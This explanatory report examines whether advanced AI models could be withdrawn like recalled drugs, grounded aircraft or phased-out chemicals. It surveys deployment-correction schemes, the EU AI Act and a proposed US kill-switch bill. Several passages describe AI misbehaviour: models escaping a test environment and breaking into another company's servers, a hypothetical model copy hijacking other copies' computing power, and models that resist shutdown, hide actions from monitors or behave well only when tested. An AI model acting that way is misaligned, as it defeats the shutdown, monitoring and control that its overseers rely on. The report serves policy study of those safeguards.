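# Why withdrawing advanced AI may differ from recalling drugs, aircraft and chemicals

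## What withdrawal means and what past withdrawals depended on

Withdrawing a product means ending its supply or use after it has reached the market. Manufacturers and governments have withdrawn painkillers that damaged the heart, airliners with faulty flight software, car airbags that burst and refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, sometimes at very high cost. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means general-purpose models that write, program, analyse and increasingly act on their users' behalf. If such a system proved dangerous after its release, could its developer or a government withdraw it?

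Replacing an aircraft's software overnight and ending the world's production of a refrigerant over several decades are both withdrawals, but they needed quite different things to succeed.

### Withdrawal, recall, grounding and phase-out

Withdrawal is the general term and covers both voluntary and compulsory removal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) counts a medicine as withdrawn whether a regulator or the manufacturer took it off the market, even if it later returned in a safer formulation.

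A recall is a withdrawal that also covers units users already have, so that their owners return, repair or disable them. A carmaker withdraws a model when it stops selling it, and recalls the model when it also asks existing owners to bring their cars in. In aviation, an authority grounds a type of aircraft by ordering operators not to fly it until they have fixed a fault. The aircraft stay with their operators and usually return to service.

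In November 2025 the threat of grounding backed a recall of Airbus jets. On the 28th Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family, and it asked operators to install a software or hardware protection immediately. Industry sources estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, over half the global fleet, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). "Recall" is more informative than Airbus's phrase "precautionary fleet action", since the measure applied to aircraft already in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it compulsory. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) explained that airlines had to fit a serviceable flight-control computer before the first flight on 30 November, and that only aircraft that missed the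 deadline would be grounded.

A phase-out spreads the withdrawal over years, with deadlines by use or by country. *Phase-out as a policy approach to address sustainability challenges* (Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom, 2023) defines it as a policy that deliberately ends a technology, substance or practice in steps, often with a final date and intermediate milestones. Unlike an abrupt ban, a phase-out gives industries time to adapt. It can also take a very long time, as it did with leaded petrol, the paper's opening example. An engineer discovered the additive in 1921, evidence of its dangers dates from the same decade, and strong epidemiological evidence accumulated in the 1970s, but the last service stations to sell leaded petrol, in Algeria, stopped only in July 2021.

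### What there is to withdraw in the case of AI

A current AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer, and the file is as easy to copy as any other.

Most people use hosted models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, over the internet. These models run on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users never handle the weights. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can download, copy, run and modify these open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama.

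Talk of "withdrawing AI" can therefore refer to three quite different targets:

- One version of a hosted model. Developers replace versions regularly and often run several side by side, so that removing one leaves the others in service.
- An open-weight model, of which an unknown number of copies may sit on machines that the developer has no connection with.
- Advanced AI as a class, that is, every general-purpose model above some level of ability, whoever made it, including models that nobody has trained yet.

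Research on the decline of technologies offers a close parallel: a whole technology has more inertia than a single product or component. Koretsky (2023), in *Dynamics of technological decline as socio-material unravelling*, observes that a specific model of smartphone is easier to phase out than the smartphone as a communication technology, because the single model is a commodity that something else will probably replace quickly. He draws on the economist Gregory Unruh's earlier argument that replacing a component, such as one type of engine, can look like continuity at the level of the whole system, because people still drive.

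Drug recalls are near the bottom of this scale. When the American company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, it removed one molecule, from one manufacturer, prescribed for a limited set of complaints. Pharmacists went on selling other painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen. A developer does something similar when it retires a faulty version of a hosted model and sends its users' requests to the previous version. Its task is arguably easier than Merck's, because patients had Vioxx tablets at home, while users of a hosted model have nothing to send back. An open-weight model is more like a medicine whose buyers can make more doses themselves. Withdrawing advanced AI as a class would be like removing all painkillers in every country, including those still in development, which no drug regulator has tried.

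### Seven enabling conditions

The seven conditions below, which made past withdrawals workable, are this report's synthesis of the historical cases that follow. No author discussed here proposes them as a set.

1. People can trace the harm to the product.
2. An authority has the power to order its removal.
3. Few parties control the supply.
4. Someone can locate the units already in use.
5. The product has a bounded function, so that one knows what stops when it goes.
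6. A substitute exists that does not carry the same hazard.
7. The product does not shape the judgement of the people who judge it.

These conditions make withdrawal easier but are not strictly required. Several of the withdrawals below went ahead with one of them missing or only partly met, though usually more slowly or less completely.

Harm from a drug can be hard to trace, as it was with Vioxx. Merck had sold the drug since 1999, largely to people with arthritis, many of them at an age when heart attacks are common anyway. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. In a later trial of about 2,600 people, those on Vioxx had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

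Authorities and manufacturers have often acted on much less. For 330 of their 462 withdrawn medicines (71%), Onakpoya and colleagues found nothing stronger than case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Only 33 withdrawals rested on randomised trials or systematic reviews. The share resting on case reports fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group has only 26 products. In practice, then, the condition has meant that someone could link the harm to the product plausibly enough to act, and stricter proof was rare. Case reports work well when an unusual injury follows soon after a dose. They would probably not have settled the case of Vioxx, because the injury was common and the excess showed up only in a comparison of groups.

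Of these cases, regulators had the most power to order removal in aviation and the least with asbestos. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator grounded the type the day after the second crash, and others followed within days. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, was among the last to act, but its order held for 20 months, until November 2020. The harm from asbestos was at least as well established, but when the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. The US did not ban chrysotile, the last form of asbestos still entering the country, until 2024. Other governments acted much earlier, and McDowall's *The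 political economy of actively phasing out harmful industries* includes asbestos mining among its cases of industries that policymakers took active steps to close or shrink.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were easier to withdraw because a small number of chemical companies made most of them. Production was a chokepoint, a stage where one order could stop supply without anyone having to supervise every refrigerator in the world. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, worked largely by controlling production. It set timetables for nearly 100 substances and, as Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom note, gave developing countries some 10 to 18 years longer than developed ones. The parties to the treaty have since ended almost 99% of the production and consumption of these substances. Old refrigerators kept their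 gas until they wore out, which was tolerable because the treaty was concerned with the total amount in the atmosphere.

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata had to be replaced quickly, because each one could kill the person in front of it. The propellant in their inflators degraded with heat and humidity, and some inflators then exploded and threw metal fragments into the car. The recall grew to cover about 67 million airbags in the United States alone. Cars have identification numbers and registered owners, so manufacturers could trace the airbags about as well as any consumer product can be traced. But good records weren't enough to get every airbag replaced. Millions were still on the road years after the first notices, because owners had moved, sold the car or ignored the letter, and replacement parts were short.

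The 737 MAX also shows how a bounded function makes withdrawal easier to plan. Airlines had 387 of them in service when they were grounded. They knew which flights each one was due to make, so they could work out in advance which to cancel and which to give to other aircraft. The grounding was expensive for Boeing and its customers, but its effect on flights was largely predictable. The effects of withdrawing a material with many uses, such as asbestos, are much harder to predict.

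The 2025 Airbus recall is the case closest to AI in terms of what replaced the withdrawn product. EASA traced the fault to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced in an onboard computer. For newer aircraft, the fix was "essentially a reverse of a recent update", according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). It took a few hours at most, and technicians could do it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. In most cases, the safe substitute was the version that airlines had been flying shortly before, which already had a service record, and this was much of the reason the recall was so fast. The fault came to light in an incident on JetBlue flight 1230 on 30 October. EASA issued its emergency order 29 days later, with a deadline two days after that.

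The replacements for CFCs had no such record. Governments at first supported hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Replacing a hazardous product with one that has a hazard of its own is called regrettable substitution. According to IISD's *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?*, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well. The phase-out of CFCs still achieved its original purpose, so a withdrawal can succeed even when the substitute is imperfect.

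The condition about judges has the least historical evidence, mainly because earlier products met it without anyone having to think about it. Producers have influenced the people who judged their products. The FAA had delegated part of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and Onakpoya and colleagues list conflicts of interest among the reasons why health professionals fail to report adverse reactions. But in these cases the influence came from people with an interest in the product, not from the product itself. The nearest exception is medicines that act on the mind. Of the 462 withdrawals, 52 (11%) involved drug abuse and dependence, so some users strongly wanted to keep the product, partly because of the drug's effect on them. Regulators could withdraw those medicines because the officials making the decision were not usually taking them.

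### How the conditions compare with research on phase-outs

Separate research on how societies abandon established technologies, most of it about energy and the environment, supports several of the conditions. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom regard state authority, which governments sometimes delegate to international institutions, as central to phase-outs. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues conclude in *From terminating to transforming* (2021) that the availability of alternatives is one of two factors that govern whether and how fast a transition can happen. Past experience also suggests that a bounded target matters. Turnheim notes in *Destabilisation, decline and phase-out in transitions research* (2023) that phase-outs have mostly dealt with specific products, substances or practices, from asbestos and mercury to indoor smoking, though he mentions exceptions such as the dismantling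 of tramways.

The other factor that Rinscheid and colleagues name, how far the existing system has already lost its stability, has no counterpart among the seven conditions. Turnheim and Geels (2013), in *The destabilisation of existing regimes*, followed the British coal industry from 1913 to 1967 and explained its decline as an interaction between growing outside pressures, the industry's responses to them, and a gradual weakening of commitment to the established way of doing things. A companion study, *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (2012), treats decline as a process with technical, economic, political and cultural sides. On this account, a hazardous product can stay in use for decades because too many people remain committed to it, even though a regulator could remove it at any time.

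The end of coal power in Britain fits the account well. Isoaho and Markard (2020) found that coal declined within a few years once the industry's resistance had collapsed. They give three essential causes: the promises of "clean coal" failed, wind power spread quickly, and various policies kept up the pressure. Only the spread of wind power matches a condition on the list, the one about a substitute. The promise of clean coal is an example of a general pattern Turnheim describes, in which established firms use their technical and financial resources to promote small improvements to their existing products over more radical alternatives.

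Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020), in *Deliberate decline*, argue that better alternatives alone will not dislodge carbon-intensive systems because these suffer from lock-in, a state in which a technology stays in use because leaving it costs more than adopting it did. In their summary of the argument, *Decline in carbon-intensive arrangements can help mitigate climate change* (2020), in Advanced Science News, they add that successful phase-outs depend on retraining workers, lowering the risk of investment in the alternatives, and making the public see the old technology less favourably. These conditions mattered little in the withdrawal of Vioxx but matter a great deal when whole regions depend on the product for their living.

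The seven conditions concern whether an order to remove a product could work, while the research on phase-outs concerns whether anyone would issue such an order and stand by it. Sweden, for example, adopted a phase-out of nuclear power and later reversed it. The conditions probably cover most of what matters for withdrawing one version of a hosted model, but withdrawing advanced AI as a class also depends on political decisions that they leave out.

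The same research suggests that a successful withdrawal can remove one substance and leave the wider class in use. Bans on the pesticide DDT ended most of its use, but Rinscheid and colleagues point out that the bans coincided with new systems for authorising pesticides and significant growth in the production and use of pesticides overall. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom found that scholars writing about ozone-depleting substances describe the phase-out as substituting one substance for another, and never as transforming the wider system. In the terms used above for AI, this phase-out, the most successful global withdrawal on record, was therefore much closer to replacing a version than to giving up a class.

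### The record of withdrawn medicines

Famous cases make the record of withdrawals look better than it is, because people remember the fast or dramatic ones. A review by Onakpoya and colleagues helps correct this. They searched the World Health Organization's lists of banned and withdrawn products, drug regulators' websites, standard reference works and medical databases for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected harm, and found 644 products. They excluded 96 that were herbal or sold without prescription, 75 that companies had dropped for commercial reasons and a few others, leaving 462. For each, they counted how many years passed between the earliest published report of the adverse reaction responsible and the first withdrawal.

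The median delay between reports of harm and withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was 15 years or more. For medicines launched after 1960 the median was three years, but some of this improvement may be an artefact, because a medicine launched in 2000 cannot show a delay of 20 years in data that end in 2013. Onakpoya and colleagues saw no consistent shortening of the delay among the post-1960 medicines. Reports of harm have tended to appear sooner after launch in recent decades, but the time from report to withdrawal did not shrink correspondingly.

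These figures count only the time until the first country withdrew each medicine. Patients in other countries often waited longer or never saw the medicine withdrawn. Only 43 of the 462 medicines (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. The worldwide share may understate how widely withdrawals spread, because some of these medicines were perhaps never sold in most countries, but that hardly explains the gap between continents. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, the review records 309 products withdrawn somewhere in Europe and 63 in Africa, and it links the difference to weak regulatory capacity. By the World Health Organization's assessment, only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring the safety of medicines. The sample also includes only medicines that were withdrawn somewhere, so it cannot show how often a medicine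 that should have been withdrawn stayed on sale everywhere.

Medicines meet the conditions that make withdrawal possible about as well as any product does. They have licensed manufacturers, specialised regulators, defined uses and, often, alternatives. Even so, if an AI model stayed in service for three years after the first credible report of harm and was then withdrawn in some countries but not others, that would be unremarkable by the standard of medicines. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* also found some withdrawn medicines on governments' lists of the medicines their health systems most need. Anyone who argues that AI can be withdrawn like a drug therefore has to accept that drugs often remain available somewhere, while to argue that AI cannot be withdrawn, one has to show that it would do worse than this.

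## The view that AI can be recalled like other products

On 25 July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee asked three AI experts what rules the technology needed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed among other things that the law treat a dangerous AI system much like a dangerous car. "Systems that break the rules must be recalled from the market", he told the senators (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official record, 2024). His examples of broken rules ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

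Russell valued recall largely as a deterrent. He estimated that companies trying to build human-level AI were attracting about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no public agency could match that with spending on safety research. A recall rule would lead the companies to spend their own money on safety. A company barred from selling its system until it could show that the system would never repeat an offence might go out of business, so it would have good reason to find out beforehand how the system worked, or to redesign it.

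Taken literally, this rule is very strict. All the language models of 2023 sometimes generated false statements about real people. Russell expected developers to argue that they could not prevent this because the models have no notion of truth, and he told the senators that this was no excuse. A regulator who agreed might have had to withdraw every chatbot on sale over a fault that no developer knew how to fix. Later proposals for AI recalls have mostly reserved them for much graver harm.

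Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, supported recalls on narrower grounds. He wanted models to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aircraft do. But the science of testing was young, and he expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a model would pass its tests but prove unsafe. Regulators would therefore need a way to recall or modify models already in use. Recalls of other products rest on the same reasoning. Regulators had approved Vioxx and certified the 737 MAX, for example, before either reached the market.

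Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, liked the idea but said of recalls that "there have to be teeth to it". As a state attorney general, he had found that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product. The Takata airbags still on the road years after the first notices support his point. A hosted model avoids this problem because its users have nothing to send back. The strongest argument for treating AI as an ordinary product is that if recalls work tolerably for millions of cars and pill bottles, they should work better for a product that never leaves its maker's computers.

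A recall still depends on someone noticing the fault. Russell told Blumenthal that companies would have to report incidents before anyone could order a recall, and all three witnesses supported a duty to report like the one in aviation.

### Deployment corrections

Two months after the hearing, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the first detailed scheme for restricting or withdrawing a model after release in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They cited the senators' discussion of recalls. They argued that tests before release would miss some dangers because the tests were immature, because some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and because a deceptive model might behave well when it detected a test. Unlike drugs, models can also become more capable after release, as users connect them to new tools or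 find better ways of instructing them.

The scheme has five kinds of restriction:

- Restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or groups, or keeping access only for an approved list.
- Limits on frequency, such as a cap on the number of prompts per hour or on the number of applications that can use the model.
- Restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering out dangerous answers, reducing how much text the model can take into account, or stopping users from training it further.
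- Restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from the web and other software.
- Shutdown.

A developer can combine these options, for instance by letting outside auditors keep a capability that it removes for everyone else. This flexibility is an advantage AI has over other products. Merck could not lower the dose of Vioxx tablets already in people's homes, so it had to either leave them there or recall them. The developer of a hosted model has many options in between, and it can reverse most of them within hours if the alarm proves false.

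Shutdown takes four forms. In a full market removal, the developer ends access to the current model, and to earlier versions if going back to them might not solve the problem. Powering off means cutting electricity to the part of the data centre that runs the model. Decommissioning destroys the model, along with associated data or equipment. Under a moratorium, the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft, the developer may not release the model again until independent reviewers approve. Market removal is probably enough when the danger comes from what users do with a model. The harsher forms make more sense if the model itself might go on acting, or if someone might steal it.

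O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their four-stage process from a US government guide to handling cyberattacks. During preparation, a developer identifies what could go wrong, sets thresholds for responding, decides who may order a shutdown, and agrees with customers on a backup. During monitoring, it watches how the model behaves and sorts real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it informs the authorities, contains the damage, fixes the cause and moves critical customers to their backup. During recovery, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the fault.

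An invented case shows how the stages fit together. One night, about 15% of a model's answers become unrelated to the questions, and the share then rises. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory answers, suspends access for all but a few essential customers. By five in the morning, the security team has found that the stray answers all concern biology and concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down on her own authority. The company later learns that a copy of the model, which a user had asked to develop an antiviral drug, had hijacked requests going to other copies to use their computing power.

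AI shutdowns up to 2023 were easier than withdrawing a widely used model is likely to be. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced offensive output, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They expected companies to hesitate more when withdrawing a model would break customers' software and might drive those customers to a less careful competitor. As remedies, they suggested contracts that let companies restrict a model, and a mutual fund to share the losses, like those shipowners use to insure one another.

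They excluded open-weight models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" once anyone could run a copy. The same applies to models with stolen weights. They saw one partial remedy. Running a large model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, most of which belongs to cloud companies, so those companies could help identify and shut down a harmful service even if it used an open-weight model. This would do little about a copy on a private machine. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company has to withdraw its well-guarded model because people are using another company's leaked model to defeat its safeguards.

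The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, uses the scheme's vocabulary. Its main section has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title and lists measures that closely match those in the paper, including throttling, shutdown and the use of an earlier version. The paper probably influenced the bill directly, but this is unproven because the bill does not cite it. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Both texts include withdrawal alongside milder measures, as O'Brien and colleagues had done.

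### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has a law under which it can demand the recall of a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes much of its vocabulary from the EU's product safety rules. It defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, since it stops further supply but does not affect systems already delivered. The Act defines recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers, the organisations that use it in their work. Including disabling makes the definition workable for software, which cannot be physically returned.

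Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Where it considers this necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request milder measures, such as meeting ordinary legal duties or reducing a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before making a request, it can open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. Although these measures are called requests, a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

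Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand a recall until 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had entered into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The postponed duties include a provider's duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not comply. The amendment did not postpone the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

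The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and Article 93 applies the same words to models without further explanation. For a hosted model the meaning is fairly clear, since the provider can cut off access for users in the EU. The terms are harder to apply to an open-weight model, since its provider could take down the official download page but not the copies that people have already made. A provider could also recall a model in the EU and keep offering it elsewhere, much as many medicines stayed on sale abroad after one country withdrew them.

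### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable statute. The closest bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed an incident that resembles the invented case of the hijacked requests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Russell had told the Senate three years earlier that systems should have a kill switch in case they break into other computers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, supported it.

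Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down altogether.

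The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes events that may do no damage, such as an AI interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone died, but a strong suspicion that a model is dangerous would not be enough. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, much longer than the two days that EASA gave airlines to protect their Airbus jets.

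A company that received an order would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. Preserving the weights helps investigators and lets the company restore the model later, but it also means that the most dangerous part of the product survives the shutdown. Decommissioning, as O'Brien and colleagues describe it, could by contrast destroy the weights. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

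The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. Some developers earn many times more and might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to shut down.

The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which experts deliberately provoke a system to find its faults. Without this exclusion, companies might have to report every failure that a good test is meant to produce. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that made it urgent. The Department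 of Homeland Security could argue that a test is no longer structured once the AI is inside another company's servers. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

As of late November 2026, the bill was still before the House Committee on Homeland Security. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to propose his own kill switch bill in the Senate, and that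 senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance.

### Whether narrower remedies should come first

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, defends his bill with the same comparison Russell used. US agencies order recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, and he sees no reason why AI should be the one machine that nobody can turn off. He adds that the government has already acted without a proper law, when a Commerce Department export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

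The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, saw that order as a warning about recalls. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado accepts that the government needs the power to switch a model off but objects to using it first. In her view, officials who learn of a weakness in a model's safeguards should tell the company in confidence, give it a fixed time to repair the fault, and go further only if the repair fails. Even then, they should first try smaller steps, such as blocking the dangerous function or limiting access to vetted users. She notes that Mythos 5 later returned on such terms, which suggests to her that a narrower remedy had been available all along. She thinks a global shutdown should be the last resort unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe.

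Maldonado also wants officials to show that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. If it is, a shutdown does little for security and drives users to models that no US authority can repair or switch off. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because a patient who stops taking one painkiller does not usually switch to an identical one from a maker outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Applied strictly, though, her test could eventually prevent officials from restricting anything, because more abilities will be available elsewhere as open-weight models improve.

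Lieu has not answered her directly, but his article contains a reply. He argues that the June order was blunt because the law offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that his bill would add the missing steps: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". His office also presented the bill as establishing a graduated response. However, the bill's text does not require the Secretary to try a restriction first. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a global shutdown over a minor fault. The graduated framework appears only as something the Secretary must consider when writing the rules on technical capacity.

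Lieu and Maldonado largely agree on the need for a clear law with intermediate steps, but they differ over timing. Maldonado wants the company to get written notice and a chance to repair the fault before the government acts, while Lieu's bill lets a company object only afterwards. Maldonado's procedure comes from software security, where engineers can often patch a flaw within days. It suits a fault in a model's safeguards, but it is much less suited to a model that is hiding its actions from its monitors, because the company could not properly observe what it was repairing.

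### The premises of the recall view

The product-safety view assumes that someone controls the copies. Lieu told CNBC, in an interview included in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that his bill does not cover open-weight models because people can change them freely after release. Maldonado agrees that nobody can recall such models and would evaluate them before publication instead. Amodei made a similar point in 2023 when he warned the senators about uncontrolled releases. People who want recall powers and people who want to limit those powers therefore largely agree about open-weight models. Even a hosted model can have copies that its developer doesn't hold, for example at a partner company, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require such partners by contract to carry out any restriction.

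The disruption from a shutdown must also be tolerable. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives, and they want customers in critical services to have an older model, ordinary software or human staff ready to take over. For some uses, they think even relying on a backup is too risky and it would be wiser to limit AI's role from the start. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this only in part. The Secretary must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. For an emergency order, the Act requires proportionality to the incident but does not explicitly require weighing the harm that the shutdown itself would do.

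Finally, there must be a safe replacement. The bill mentions moving users to an earlier version, which was the remedy for most of the recalled Airbus jets. This works if the latest update introduced the fault. In the hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, the company could not be sure of this, so it withheld all its earlier models from customers until it could find out whether they would behave the same way.

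## The view that recall comes too late for AI

Some researchers expect two of these premises, control of the copies and tolerable disruption, to fail just when a government most needs a recall. They conclude that the decision that counts comes before release. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the gravest harms from an AI model appear only after the model has spread.
2. By then, nobody can undo the spread.
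3. These harms could be worse than anything society would lose by waiting.
4. Governments and developers must therefore use their power to refuse a model early, while refusing still has an effect.

Amodei gave the senators a reason to accept the first premise. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that it was hard to detect everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". Vioxx's dangers also became clear only after years on the market, but Merck could still withdraw it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, for which its defenders give two different reasons.

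### Copying

Amodei told the senators that after an uncontrolled release of a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. He saw a place for small and medium-sized open models, and he thought the risks of those released by 2023 were fairly limited. But the trend worried him, because he expected that within two or three years models could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who testified beside him, added that training a large model might cost $100 million, but that anyone with the weights could adapt them to a harmful purpose very cheaply. He wanted governments to stop further releases of large models while only a few companies could make them.

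In March 2026 the business author Faisal Hoque criticized the comparison with medicines in Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*. Bringing a drug to market costs $1.1 billion on average, which keeps the number of producers small, but people can build or adapt capable AI models for far less. Making a drug takes factories and shipping, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Drug trials also last years, and a new AI model could be obsolete before a review that long was finished. Hoque thinks even hosted models are vulnerable, and cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

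The most convincing of these points is that copying a model costs almost nothing. The claim that models are cheap to produce is less convincing, because the most advanced ones cost so much to train that few companies can do it, and Bengio's proposal relied on this. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities but not its weights, so shutting down the original still has some effect.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, an article for the website Lawfare, extend the point to hardware. Once an open model is out, or advanced chips have left the country, officials may have no remedy. They contrast this with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Software companies with early access could find and patch their own weaknesses, perhaps within weeks, while defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build. They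 do not call for a halt, however. They warn that licensing before release could stifle innovation, and they want the government to develop tests for open models that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. One can therefore accept that copying is irreversible and be very cautious about publishing weights without rejecting models that stay on their developers' computers.

### Dependence

Withdrawal could also become impossible without anyone copying an AI system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through many separate decisions to use AI, without any AI seizing power. They observe that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because both depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so firms need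 people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would still have votes but would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their position might be somewhat like that of citizens in states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes, which can more easily ignore them.

Institutions might not be able to correct one another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would keep their spending power but would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and firms or countries that held back would lose out to those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". They also think that making each AI system do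 what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan that would.

A recall is poorly suited to this problem because no particular version of any model is at fault, and because the voters and officials who would have to demand the withdrawal are losing influence.

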